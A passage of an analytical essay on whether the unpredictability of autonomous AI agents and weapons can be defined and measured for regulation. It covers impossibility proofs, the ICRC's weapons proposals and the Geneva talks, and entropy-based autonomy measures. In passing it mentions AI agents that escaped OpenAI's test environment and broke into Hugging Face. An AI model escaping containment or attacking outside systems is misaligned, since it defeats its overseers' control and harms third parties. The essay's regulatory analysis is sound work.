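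The argument also doesn't extend from actions to outcomes. Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky on the "weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes", and also quotes two people who think much remains foreseeable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expects a superintelligence to reshape the world according to its values, so anyone who knew what values its makers would give it could roughly predict the outcome. The physicist Michael Nielsen suggests working by exclusion, starting with whatever is physically impossible. Exclusions would suit a regulator well, but those based on human engineering are less dependable than those based on physics, as the agents that got out of OpenAI's test environment showed.

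Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible. This follows only if some of the unforeseen actions could do serious harm, which is plausible for an agent with access to the internet and a bank account. The proof also gives no reason to think that less capable systems are predictable. Yampolskiy mentions that an AI less competent than people overall could still surprise them by searching among options that people handle badly.

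The proof gives only a yes-or-no answer, and it applies only to systems smarter than everybody. Yampolskiy suggests two ways to make unpredictability a matter of degree. One is to treat the amount of surprise as proportional to the gap in intelligence between the observer and the agent. But that gap has no agreed unit, and a chess program would get a high score for being good at chess.

The other is *Bayesian surprise*, which measures how far an observation changes the observer's beliefs. Suppose an observer thinks a booking agent is equally likely to be cautious or reckless. After seeing it accept a risky deal, the observer thinks it is 90% likely to be reckless. The surprise is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits.

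Bayesian surprise has an advantage over entropy because it ignores pure chance and responds to what the observer had failed to understand. A coin that everyone knows to be fair has an entropy of 1 bit on every toss, but its Bayesian surprise is zero because nobody learns anything about the coin. Its weakness as a regulatory trigger is that it depends on what the observer believed beforehand, so a company could lower its score by choosing an observer who expected the worst. An observer can also calculate it only after the agent has acted, or as an average over everything the agent might do, which again requires a list of possible actions.

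### The argument from computability

Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, reaches a similar conclusion without comparing anyone's intelligence. The argument is that any genuinely autonomous system must be unpredictable from outside. Azadi calls a system autonomous if it meets three conditions:

- It has internal states that do not depend only on its current input.
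- It generates actions that outside stimuli do not fully determine.
- It can read from its environment and write to it.

This differs from autonomy in the sense of acting without human direction or approval. The proof then runs as follows:

1. A system that is autonomous in this sense and can achieve arbitrary goals is *Turing-complete*, meaning that with enough time and memory it can carry out any computation that any computer can. Azadi argues for this by building an example. The agent's internal states stand in for those of a general-purpose computer, the environment serves as the tape on which it reads and writes symbols, and the agent's goal is to reach the state in which the computation stops.
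2. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work out, for every possible program and input, whether that program will ever stop.
3. So no program can work out, for every starting point, whether a Turing-complete agent will ever reach its goal.

Mathematicians call a question of this kind *undecidable*. Azadi infers that for some starting points, the only way to learn what the agent will do is to let it run.

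The step from Turing's theorem to the conclusion is standard. The problem is the claim about Turing-completeness, which depends mostly on the words "can achieve arbitrary goals". Azadi includes them there but omits them from the main theorem, that autonomy implies undecidability. Without them the theorem is false. A thermostat with a timer meets all three conditions because it keeps track of the hour whatever the temperature, switches the heating on at six without any outside stimulus, and both senses and warms the room. Yet anyone who has read its manual can predict its behaviour.

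Azadi also needs to show that all agents that meet the conditions are Turing-complete, but the example shows only that some are, which nobody doubts. The example uses internal rules chosen to make the agent behave like a general-purpose computer, whereas an actual agent already has its own rules, which may not have that effect.

Real agents also have limited memory, as Azadi acknowledges, and questions about a machine with limited memory and no outside input are always decidable in principle. In practice, such a machine can have too many states to check. With only 300 bits of memory, it has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

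Regulators seldom need to answer the undecidable question of whether something will *ever* happen from *any* starting point. They might want to know whether this agent is likely to spend more than 400 euros in the next hour. A tester could estimate this by running the agent for an hour in a simulated environment, repeating that a thousand times and counting the runs in which it spends more than that. The estimate would be only as good as the simulation, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

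Relying on work by the biologist Johannes Jaeger, Azadi also states that AI systems, however complex, cannot have genuine autonomy. If so, the theorem does not apply to AI agents at all. But the three conditions do not support this exclusion, since a software agent with a memory and a web browser seems to meet them.

The argument is even less useful to a regulator than Yampolskiy's. A system is either Turing-complete or not, and practically every general-purpose programming language is, so the test would put an idle laptop in the same class as the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Azadi mentions comparing how much information flows from agent to environment with how much flows the other way, but leaves degrees of autonomy to future research.

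### The observer, the information and the outcomes

Eagle describes a thought experiment by the statistician Ronald Fisher. A woman claims that she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into a cup first. The experimenters give her eight cups in random order, four of them with the milk first. There are 70 possible orders, so if she can't taste the difference, she has log₂ 70, or about 6.1 bits, of uncertainty about the order. The experimenters have none, because they wrote the order down. The cups are the same for everyone, so the uncertainty must depend partly on what each person knows.

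Eagle accordingly defines unpredictability relative to a predictor who has certain evidence and uses a certain theory. An event is random for that predictor if the evidence does not change its probability, and there are degrees of unpredictability between this extreme and certainty. The degree is not a matter of opinion once we specify how precisely the predictor can observe, how much the predictor can compute and which theory applies. Laws already regulate relative quantities, such as a car's speed, which is usually measured relative to the road.

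A measure of unpredictability has to specify the *observer* making the predictions. Choices in the literature differ widely. Yampolskiy's proof concerns an unaided person, who would find it hard to predict even a pocket calculator multiplying twelve-digit numbers. Eagle prefers a scientific community to an individual. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) allows any technology consistent with the laws of physics, and by that standard Rule 110 is entirely predictable. A regulator would want something in between, such as a trained tester with a fixed budget of time and computing power. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* includes such a budget in its definition of unpredictability.

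The definition of the measure also has to specify what information the observer has. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, was far easier to foresee for anyone who knew about the message board. A developer's own engineers, with full access to the logs, would give the agent a lower unpredictability score than a bank or hotel that deals with it from outside. The engineers' information is the right kind to use for deciding whether the developer can supervise the agent, while the bank's or hotel's is right for deciding whether other people can protect themselves.

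A measure of unpredictability also has to specify the *outcomes* being predicted. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents tend to choose similar types of action each time they repeat a task but vary the order, so the same agent would look fairly predictable if the outcomes were types of action and much less so if they were sequences of actions. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* recommends forecasting measurable results such as safety rather than individual steps. A regulator's list of outcomes should consist mostly of harms, with a time limit and an entry for anything unforeseen.

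Under a full specification for the booking agent, a trained tester might estimate the probability that the agent will spend more than 400 euros without approval within 24 hours. The tester would have the user's instructions, the agent's permissions and the logs of 1,000 earlier bookings. The resulting score would not be comparable with one from a tester who had no logs, or who had to predict which hotel the agent would choose.

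## The proposed ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons

The law of war already requires a commander to judge, before an attack, whether the target is military and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that initiated the Geneva Conventions, argues that some autonomous weapons make this judgement impossible and that states should therefore ban them. Its proposal develops unpredictability as a legal criterion further than any other.

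In this debate, an autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Its sensors compare the surroundings with a *target profile*, such as the shape, heat and speed of a certain type of tank, and the weapon strikes when it finds a match. A missile that steers itself towards a target chosen by a person does not count, even if its guidance system is sophisticated.

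### The argument of 2019

Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. The ICRC (2019) presented its argument about predictability at these talks in March 2019.

The argument starts from the attacker's duties. People who plan an attack must know enough about the weapon and the circumstances to tell whether the attack will be lawful, and the law generally requires a high level of certainty. If they are unsure whether someone is a civilian, they must treat that person as one. They must also do everything feasible to call off an attack if the target turns out not to be military.

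An autonomous weapon makes these duties harder to meet, because the person who activates it does not know exactly when, where or what it will strike. The legal assessment therefore depends on assumptions that have to stay true until the weapon fires, perhaps hours later.

The ICRC defines predictability as knowledge of how the weapon will function in the circumstances of use and what effects it will have. Reliability, by contrast, is how consistently the weapon works as intended. Both depend on the weapon's design, its task, its environment, and how the weapon and environment interact. For example, a warship might carry a gun that automatically fires at fast objects approaching the ship. On the open sea, its user can be fairly sure that anything it hits will be a missile or an enemy aircraft. Near a busy airport, the user could be much less sure, even though the gun and its task would be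 the same.

The ICRC concludes that a weapon "unpredictable by design" would be unlawful in itself, whatever its user intends. The legal basis is the existing ban on *indiscriminate weapons*, which are weapons that users cannot direct at a specific military target or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. Users who cannot foresee what a weapon will do cannot direct it or limit its effects in these ways.

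The statement applies this reasoning to weapons with software that sets its own goals, or that learns or changes after activation. It calls these weapons inherently unpredictable, because any assessment the user made when activating them would immediately become invalid. It suggests only that self-organising swarms, in which many weapons coordinate among themselves, "could raise similar concerns".

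The reasoning is strong for a weapon that rewrites its own target profile, because the profile is one of the main things the user checked. It is weaker for learning in general. A weapon that recalibrated its heat sensor as the evening cooled would also be adapting after activation, but its strikes would probably become easier to predict. A weapon whose software never changes may still meet a situation that nobody tested, and the ICRC acknowledges that testers cannot try every possible input from the environment. The ICRC also objects that nobody can explain how machine-learning software works, but opaque software can be easy to predict, like the neural network that reads postcodes.

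The ICRC gave no number for how much unpredictability would break the law. It found the amount hard to specify, and asked governments what level of predictability they thought the law required. It cited this lack of clarity as one reason states should agree on limits.

### The current definition

In May 2021 the ICRC recommended new treaty rules that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, ban those that target people, and restrict the rest. Its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, published in October 2025 and reissued that December, keeps this structure. The proposed ban on unpredictable weapons now covers those whose workings and effects the user cannot "understand, predict and explain", whether because of the weapon's design or the way somebody uses it.

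A weapon's unpredictability can therefore depend on the setting in which it is used. A weapon whose effects its user could never foresee well enough would be illegal everywhere. A more predictable weapon would still be illegal in a setting where its user could not foresee its effects, and the paper compares using it there to firing blind. One of the paper's examples is a weapon set to attack troop carriers in an area where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it.

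The definition specifies much of what is needed to measure unpredictability. The observer is the commander or other user at the moment of activation. This person needs to know, among other things, how the sensors work, what the target profile contains, how the weapon might malfunction and how it would react to enemy deception. The outcomes are all the possible strikes in the area and period in which the weapon is active. The definition lacks only a number for how predictable the effects must be. Users must be able to predict them "with a reasonable degree of certainty", but the paper does not specify whether a weapon that mistakes one civilian truck in a hundred for a military one would meet this standard.

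Requiring explanation as well as prediction also makes the class of unpredictable weapons larger than its name suggests. A weapon with an excellent record in realistic tests could fall into it because nobody can explain how its software recognises a tank. There may be good reason to doubt predictions based on that record, since the enemy will try to create conditions unlike the tests. A regulator could address that doubt by demanding harder tests rather than an explanation.

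The paper is stricter about swarms than the 2019 statement. A complex swarm may show *emergent behaviour*, meaning patterns that nobody programmed into its individual members, so forecasts have to rely on probability distributions. The ICRC finds it difficult to accept that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects on that basis. Reliance on probabilities cannot be the whole problem, because gunners have long described artillery accuracy probabilistically, by the radius of the circle in which half the shells should land. They can estimate this radius by firing many shells at a range. A swarm's behaviour depends much more on what it meets, so a similar trial would be less useful for predicting what it would do in the next battle.

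Software that learns also creates a problem for legal reviews. States that have joined the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must check whether a new weapon would be lawful, and check again if a modification changes how it works. If a weapon began selecting targets differently in the middle of an attack, the state that owns it would have to review it again before the next strike.

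### Making the setting more predictable

Weapons outside the two banned classes would still face limits under the ICRC's scheme:

- They could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships.
- Their users would have to limit how long they operate, over what area, and how many targets they engage.
- They could operate only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
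- A person would have to be able to supervise them and switch them off in time, as far as feasible. Otherwise they would need a mechanism to destroy or disable themselves.

Most of these limits make the weapon's effects more predictable without any change to its software. Suppose a weapon circles above a road, waiting for military trucks, and its sensors cannot distinguish them from a certain type of civilian truck. If civilian trucks of this type arrive at random at an average rate of *r* per hour, the chance that at least one arrives within *t* hours is:

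chance = 1 − e^(−rt)

With one such truck every ten hours on average, the chance is about 10% if the weapon is active for one hour and 91% if it is active for a day. If the weapon looks for tanks instead, and something civilian matches the profile only once in 1,000 hours, the chance over a day is about 2%. Watching two similar roads instead of one would double *r*.

Limiting the type of target also helps because the legal status of some targets changes. A tank remains a military object, but a civilian bus is a lawful target only while it carries soldiers to the front. It may be carrying soldiers when somebody activates the weapon at eight, and civilians again by ten. A person's status can change within seconds. A sensor may mistake a soldier raising both hands to surrender for one raising a rifle, and a white flag means surrender to some states but a wish to negotiate to others. This is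 one of the ICRC's main reasons for wanting a separate ban on weapons that target people.

According to the ICRC, armed forces already use most autonomous weapons within limits like these. The weapons typically attack missiles, radars or warships in places without civilians. Many are fixed in place, and a person supervises almost all of them. But armed forces are developing weapons for more kinds of targets and situations. The ICRC also warned in 2019 that limits on operation would be enough only "in the narrowest of circumstances", because most conflict environments are so unpredictable.

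### The landmine

The ICRC classes anti-personnel landmines as "rudimentary autonomous weapons" because they detect their victims and explode without human intervention. A landmine needs no software, and its mechanism is simple. It explodes whenever somebody steps on it, but the person who buries it cannot know when that will happen or whether it will kill a soldier or a child.

The conditional entropy of a landmine's explosion given a footstep is close to zero, as it is for the thermostat. Nearly all the uncertainty is about who will step on the mine and when. The landmine would therefore rank among the most predictable weapons if the measure covered only the device, but among the least predictable if it covered the mine's interaction with the environment over its whole working life.

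Even the broader measure could mislead. Suppose the outcome to predict is whether a minefield will ever injure a civilian. As the probability rises over the years from 50% towards 100%, the entropy falls from 1 bit towards zero, although the minefield has become more dangerous. A ban based only on entropy would be strictest on a minefield with even odds of injuring a civilian. The law's second requirement, that users be able to *limit* the effects, therefore matters as much as their ability to foresee them.

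States first tried to make mines safer by controlling the conditions in which they were used. In 1907 they agreed that certain sea mines must become harmless once their users lost control of them. A 1980 protocol restricted landmines, and a stricter version in 1996 required measures such as fencing and monitoring, and limited how long some mines could remain active. Most states then decided that these limits were not enough, and in 1997 they banned mines designed to explode when a person approaches or touches them. Anti-vehicle mines remained legal. The ICRC credits the 1997 treaty with a vast decrease in victims, although some military powers have refused to give up the weapons.

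The 1997 ban was based on the type of trigger, a design feature that an inspector can check, so nobody had to measure unpredictability. The Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) exempts a weapon of this kind only if it releases fewer than ten smaller bombs. Each of these has to seek out and attack just one target, and needs electronic means of destroying and deactivating itself. The stated purpose of these conditions is to avoid indiscriminate effects over an area, so the limit of ten is a proxy, like the 250-gram threshold for drones.

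*The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), a study by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes how consistent a system's performance is with its past performance, how well people can anticipate its specific actions, and how well they can anticipate the effects of using it. By these measures, a landmine is very consistent, but its specific actions are hard to anticipate. People can easily anticipate what its explosion will do to a person, but not who that person will be.

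The UNIDIR study also called for standard metrics of predictability. No agreed metric for weapons seems to have appeared in the six years since. The drafts in Geneva instead require weapons to be "adequately" predictable, or their effects to be "adequately" anticipated. The consistency score of Rabanser and colleagues comes close to UNIDIR's first kind of predictability, but they designed it for software agents.

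### The talks in Geneva

In 2023 the states in the weapons convention asked a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) to agree on elements of an instrument, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. The group's Dutch chair turned states' proposals into a draft, the *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025). Its December 2025 version would prohibit using these weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires.

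This wording is narrower than the ICRC's definition. It bars uses with unforeseeable effects and does not require anyone to explain how the weapon works, although another provision bars inherently indiscriminate weapons. States "should" ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters, including through real-time machine learning, without human intervention, but the text does not ban learning after activation outright. States should also restrict the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements, but the text sets no numerical limits.

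A July 2026 draft went further in one respect, by requiring predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability (paragraph 39). The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) welcomed these requirements. But the draft had dropped an earlier restriction to targets that are military by nature, and the ICRC wanted this put back, along with a ban on weapons that target people.

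In the last week of the talks, some delegations objected to the terminology in paragraph 39. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the September 3 session, records the chair explaining that these delegations did not regard the terms as agreed in the law of war or as having a shared interpretation. The chair did not name the disputed terms, but predictability and explainability are likely candidates. The group adopted its report by consensus the next day. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting a week later, Austria's delegate regretted that important paragraphs had been removed and that a few delegations had demanded major changes at the last minute.

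Other governments objected to any new obligations. Russia told the same meeting that existing law fully applies to these weapons, that it saw no convincing case for further prohibitions, and that states should choose their own methods of human control. According to the United Nations, Turkey had stated before the group adopted its report that the text created no new legal duties and should not be a step towards a binding treaty. It added that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. If other states take the same view, outside experts will find it very hard to check claims about a weapon's predictability.

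Russia's objection has some merit, because the ICRC derives most of its proposed limits from existing law. The ICRC replies that states disagree about what that law requires, and that a treaty would settle the disagreement. A treaty could do this for rules such as the ban on targeting people. But a ban on effects that users cannot anticipate "as required by" existing law would leave the disagreement about predictability largely unresolved, because it does not specify how predictable the effects must be.

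By September 2026 more than 70 states supported using the group's work as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). But the convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so a few can block a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that on November 21 opposition from the United States, Russia and other major military powers prevented formal treaty negotiations. The United States preferred voluntary norms. The states instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to develop an international instrument, and put off deciding whether it would be binding. The conference's Swiss president called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

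### Lessons for civilian AI

The most useful idea for civilian regulators is to limit the setting in which an agent operates. The booking agent's user could give it a budget of 400 euros, a list of approved websites, an hour to finish and a maximum of one purchase. These limits closely match those on a weapon's targets, area, duration and number of engagements, and they would make the agent's effects more predictable even if nobody understood its model any better. A regulator could also copy the rule that a significant modification requires a new review. The Geneva group decided, as the chair recorded in the United Nations transcript, to classify weapons by what they can do, not by what they were designed to do. General-purpose agents need a similar approach, because their makers often cannot say what people will use them for.

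The case for a ban applies less well to civilian agents. The law of war already requires attackers to foresee the effects of each attack and prohibits weapons whose effects they cannot limit. Civilian law has no general ban on products with unforeseeable effects, and usually handles them through safety rules and compensation. An autonomous weapon's actions are also uses of force, so an unforeseen one can easily kill somebody. Most of a booking agent's unforeseen actions would be harmless, and a civilian rule would have to separate these from the dangerous ones. A ban on learning after activation would be especially clumsy, since it would cover a spam filter that learns from its user's corrections.

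Some of the limits would also be hard to reproduce for civilian agents. A military can sometimes choose a stretch of sea with no civilians in it, but an agent that books hotels has to deal with the public. Agents can be isolated during testing, though the break-in at Hugging Face showed that isolation can fail. Civilian regulators have one advantage over the diplomats in Geneva, because a legislature can require companies to hand over logs and submit their agents to outside tests, while military powers are unlikely to let foreign inspectors examine their weapons' software.

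## Formulas for the unpredictability of an interaction

The drafts in Geneva would require "adequate" foresight of a weapon's effects without giving a number for it. Researchers in artificial life and machine learning have defined several quantities that could provide one, but they did so to tell a living thing from its surroundings, to make robots explore, or to warn when a machine is starting to fail. A regulator who borrows one of their formulas therefore has to check what it measures.

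Most of the formulas divide time into steps. At each step the agent has an internal state M, which covers everything it stores, and the environment has a state E. One step later the agent's state is M′. For the booking agent, M might include its private notes on hotels, while E includes the web pages, the bank's records and the user.

### The entropy of the agent's next state

The simplest candidate is the conditional entropy of the agent's next state, given the state of the environment:

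H(M′|E)

A value of zero means that the environment alone determines the agent's next state. A high value means that even somebody who knew everything about the agent's surroundings would be unsure what that state will be. Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy*, used this quantity as one part of a measure of autonomy, to capture "non-heteronomy", which means that the environment does not determine what the agent does.

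Biehl and Polani (2017), in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, connect the formula with the idea of an action. They study simulated worlds, such as grids of cells that update by fixed rules. The rules decide everything that happens there, so it is hard to see how anything in such a world could act. Biehl and Polani start from the observation that people don't regard an event as an action if they understand its mechanism well enough to predict it. A sunrise, for example, is not an action. They then construct actions as events that no observer in the agent's environment can predict:

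1. Take two possible histories in which the environment is in exactly the same state at some moment, but the agent's next state differs.
2. Any outside observer is part of the environment, so the observer is also in the same state in both histories. An observer who could once tell them apart has kept no trace of the difference.
3. The observer would therefore make the same forecast in both histories, and a definite forecast would be wrong in at least one.

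H(M′|E) is above zero exactly when the agent has actions in this sense. With n alternatives, its maximum is log₂ n bits, which it reaches when all of them are equally likely. For example, four alternatives give at most 2 bits.

For a regulator, H(M′|E) is the minimum uncertainty about the agent's next state for anyone who relies only on the present state of the environment. Most people will be more uncertain. A bank or a hotel, for example, sees only part of the environment, and on average having less information cannot reduce uncertainty.

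They may be much more uncertain, because the formula ignores limits on computing power, as Rule 110 showed. A chess program that stores nothing between moves and always plays the same move in the same position scores zero, like the thermostat.

The formula also counts changes that nobody outside the agent would notice. A booking agent that shuffled its notes at random would get a high score even if it always booked the same hotel. A regulator could avoid this by replacing M′ with the agent's next action, or with a list of harms.

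Chance is a more serious problem. Biehl (2017), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, gives the extreme case of a machine that draws its next state at random from all its possible states. Its entropy is as high as possible, although its past has no influence on what it does. Biehl and Polani accept that, intuitively, random events should not count as an agent's actions. They rely on other parts of a definition of agency to exclude such events, including a requirement that agents pursue goals, but they have not yet put that requirement into mathematical form.

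### Subtracting the part that is chance

Bertschinger and colleagues remove the contribution of chance by subtraction:

autonomy = H(M′|E) − H(M′|M,E) = I(M′;M|E)

The first term is the uncertainty about the agent's next state for someone who sees only the environment. The second is the uncertainty for someone who also sees the agent's present state. The difference is how much knowing the present state reduces that uncertainty. Bertschinger and colleagues call this measure "a tentative proposal". It concerns how far a system determines its own states, not how far it acts without human approval.

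Three machines, each with one bit of memory that is either "on" or "off", illustrate the subtraction. The first is a thermostat that switches on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. The second tosses a fair coin at every step and switches on for heads and off for tails. The third alternates between on and off, and nobody outside knows which state it started in, so either is equally likely. The second and third machines do not affect their surroundings.

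| Machine | Uncertainty from outside | Uncertainty after looking inside | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Coin flipper | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Alternating device | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The coin flipper and the alternating device both have an entropy of 1 bit when measured from outside, so entropy alone cannot distinguish them. But anyone who looks inside the alternating device once can predict it from then on, while looking inside the coin flipper never helps to predict it.

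The autonomy score in effect measures how much an inspector would learn by looking inside the machine. This makes it a strange basis for imposing the strictest rules, since a single inspection would make the only machine here with a positive score fully predictable. The two parts of the uncertainty seem to call for different rules. A regulator could respond to a high autonomy score by requiring the company to keep logs and open them to inspectors. Containment makes more sense when the remainder, H(M′|M,E), is high, because inspection will not help much.

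Whether the measure counts randomness as chance or autonomy can depend on how the random numbers are generated. Suppose the coin flipper's maker replaces the coin with a software random-number generator. Each result now follows from the generator's internal state, which is part of M. The second term drops to zero and the autonomy score rises from 0 to 1 bit, although an outside observer can't see any difference. Albantakis (2021) notes in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* that the second term is zero for every deterministic agent. Software usually gets its random numbers from such generators, so the measure could classify most of the randomness in a language model's choice of words as autonomy.

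### How much history to include

The complete formula takes account of the environment's past as well as its present. Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, give it as:

Aₘ = I(Mₙ₊₁; Mₙ | Eₙ, Eₙ₋₁, …, Eₙ₋ₘ)

Here n is the present step and m is the number of earlier environment states that the observer knows. The simple version above sets m = 0, as do Ingel and colleagues. Albantakis starts counting at 1, so she calls the same quantity A₁. A rule that referred to "A₁" would have to specify which numbering it uses.

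The result can depend heavily on the length of the history. For example, a thermostat might store each temperature reading and act on it one step later. If successive readings are unrelated and equally likely to be cold or warm, an observer who sees only the present temperature has 1 bit of uncertainty about what the thermostat will do. Knowing the stored reading would remove this uncertainty, so A₀ is 1 bit. An observer who also knows the previous temperature already knows the stored reading, so A₁ is zero.

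A longer history can never raise the score, because it gives the outside observer more information but adds nothing for someone who sees the agent's state and the present environment. A company that wanted a low score would therefore choose the longest history it could justify. Albantakis asks whether an agent's memory of its environment should count towards autonomy. For regulation, the answer could depend on whether the people who have to predict the agent can see the history used to compute the score.

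### Agents that change their environment

According to Bertschinger and colleagues, the measure works well when the agent cannot influence its environment. Most agents that a regulator would care about do influence it, and this influence can hide their autonomy.

Suppose someone connects the alternating device to a lamp that shows the device's previous state. If the lamp is on, the device was on one step ago, so it is off now and will be on at the next step. Anyone who sees the lamp can predict the device, so the device's autonomy score falls from 1 bit to zero, although its mechanism has not changed.

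For agents with full control over their environment, Bertschinger and colleagues leave the environment out of the formula:

A* = I(M′;M)

This gives the alternating device 1 bit again, but it can also give 1 bit to a thermostat. If somebody heats and cools a room at alternate steps, the thermostat will alternate too, so its present state will perfectly predict its next one.

The logs of these two machines could be identical, because each machine switches on and off while something in its environment, the lamp or the room, alternates with it. An inspector would have to interfere to tell them apart. If the inspector kept the room warm, the thermostat would stay off, but if the inspector unscrewed the lamp, the alternating device would keep switching on and off.

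Bertschinger and colleagues define a causal version of their measure for interactions whose structure is known. Albantakis explains that causal measures require setting a system to chosen states and recording how it reacts, whereas the other measures use only the states it happens to pass through. A regulator using the causal version would therefore need permission to run experiments on the agent, because its logs would not be enough.

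Even the causal version can give a misleading score when a result depends on the agent and the environment jointly. One example is a lamp with a push button that toggles it on and off, where the lamp is on half the time and somebody presses the button at a random half of the steps. An observer who sees only the button has 1 bit of uncertainty about the lamp's next state, while one who also sees the lamp has none. The lamp therefore gets an autonomy score of 1 bit, the same as the alternating device, although it does nothing until a person presses the button.

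Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, show where the ambiguity comes from. The total information about the next state can be split in two ways:

I(M′;M,E) = I(M′;E) + I(M′;M|E)

I(M′;M,E) = I(M′;M) + I(M′;E|M)

The first way attributes as much of the total as possible to the environment and the rest to the agent, and the second does the reverse. For the push-button lamp, both give 0 + 1. An observer learns nothing from the button or the lamp's state alone but everything from the two together, so the whole bit is attributed to whichever is counted second.

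Ingel and colleagues use a finer method, partial information decomposition, which also separates out the information available only from both sources together. This method would identify the push-button lamp as a joint case. However, researchers have not agreed on how to calculate the parts.

Ingel and colleagues tried the method on agents that learned by trial and error in two small simulated worlds. In one, the agent moved around a grid of 25 squares and collected food that appeared in the corners. In the other, it had to memorise and imitate a repeating pattern. Some of the parts correlated strongly with how much reward the agents earned and how they behaved when the researchers disturbed their observations. The method therefore seems to detect whether an agent relies on its memory or on what it observes. This would also be useful to know about a larger agent.

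### Where the agent ends

All of these scores depend on what counts as part of the agent. Krakauer and colleagues prove that moving part of the environment inside the agent's boundary never decreases I(M′;M|E) or I(M′;M). To identify living individuals, they suggest expanding the boundary until the score stops rising.

A company trying to keep its score low would instead classify part of the agent as environment. An agent built on a language model often keeps its instructions, notes and earlier results in a text that the model rereads at every step. If the company classifies this text as part of the environment, the model has almost no state of its own, and its autonomy score will be close to zero however it behaves.

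*Integrated Information and Autonomy in the Thermodynamic Limit* (2018) makes the related objection that measures based on correlations over time have a limited ability to distinguish a system from its environment. Bertschinger and colleagues also came to doubt this distinction, which they call "seemingly innocent". A law that used their measure would need to list what belongs to the agent, including its memory files, random-number generator and any copies of it that share information.

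The score would also apply only to a particular use. Albantakis points out that information-theoretic values depend on the tasks the agent is observed performing, and so are not properties of the agent itself. Such a score would suit a regulator who licenses a booking agent for a certain set of websites, but not one who wants a single number for the underlying model.

### Empowerment

*Empowerment* is the most information that an agent's actions can carry into its own later observations. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005. If A is the agent's action and S′ is what it observes afterwards, the formula is:

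empowerment = max I(A;S′)

The maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. Engineers call this maximum a channel capacity, the most information a communication channel can carry. Here the agent is both sender and receiver, and the channel runs through the environment.

If a robot in the middle of an empty room can step in four directions and recognise where it ends up, its empowerment over one step is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. In a corner, two of the four moves leave it where it is, so it can reach only three places and its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. If somebody puts a box over it, its empowerment is zero.

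Because the formula takes a maximum, its value does not depend on what the agent actually chooses to do. Suppose the thermostat and the coin flipper control identical heaters and read identical thermometers, and that switching the heater reliably determines the next reading. Both then have an empowerment of 1 bit, even though the thermostat is completely predictable and the coin flipper is not predictable at all.

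Unpredictability in the environment lowers empowerment. If the next reading matches the switch only 9 times in 10, whichever way the switch is set, empowerment falls to 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Empowerment therefore measures influence rather than unpredictability.

Researchers typically use it in training, as *The Informational Cost of Agency* (Hafez, Reid and Nazeri, 2026) notes. They reward an agent for reaching situations where it has a lot of influence, so that it explores without a specific task.

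A regulator might also care about influence, because an unpredictable agent that can affect very little is seldom dangerous. But empowerment, like entropy, doesn't measure how much is at stake, and it omits effects that the agent never observes. For example, if the booking agent took the last room and never learned that a family had to sleep in their car as a result, that harm would add nothing to its score.

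### Bipredictability

Hafez and colleagues propose a measure of how tightly an agent and its environment are connected. Let S be the agent's observation, A its action and S′ the observation that results. Their *bipredictability* is:

P = I(S,A;S′) / [H(S) + H(A) + H(S′)]

The numerator is how much the observation and action together reveal about the result. The denominator is the sum of the uncertainties about the observation, the action and the result. A high value means the two sides of the interaction predict each other well, so a regulator trying to find unpredictable agents would look for low values.

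P cannot exceed one half, for the following reasons:

1. Two things cannot share more information than either of them contains. So the top of the fraction is at most H(S′), and also at most H(S,A), the joint uncertainty about observation and action.
2. This joint uncertainty is at most H(S) + H(A). The top is therefore no larger than the smaller of H(S) + H(A) and H(S′).
3. The smaller of two numbers is never more than half their sum, and the sum of these two is the bottom of the fraction.

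*A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, a companion paper, sets out when P reaches one half. The observation and action must be independent of each other and together determine the result, and the result must reveal both of them. For example, an agent might observe one random bit, toss a coin to choose its action, and then see a result that records both. The result carries 2 bits, so P = 2 / (1 + 1 + 2) = 1/2.

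An agent that responds to what it observes cannot satisfy the last condition, because its actions are related to its observations. Its P must therefore be below one half. Hafez and colleagues call this shortfall the "informational cost of agency".

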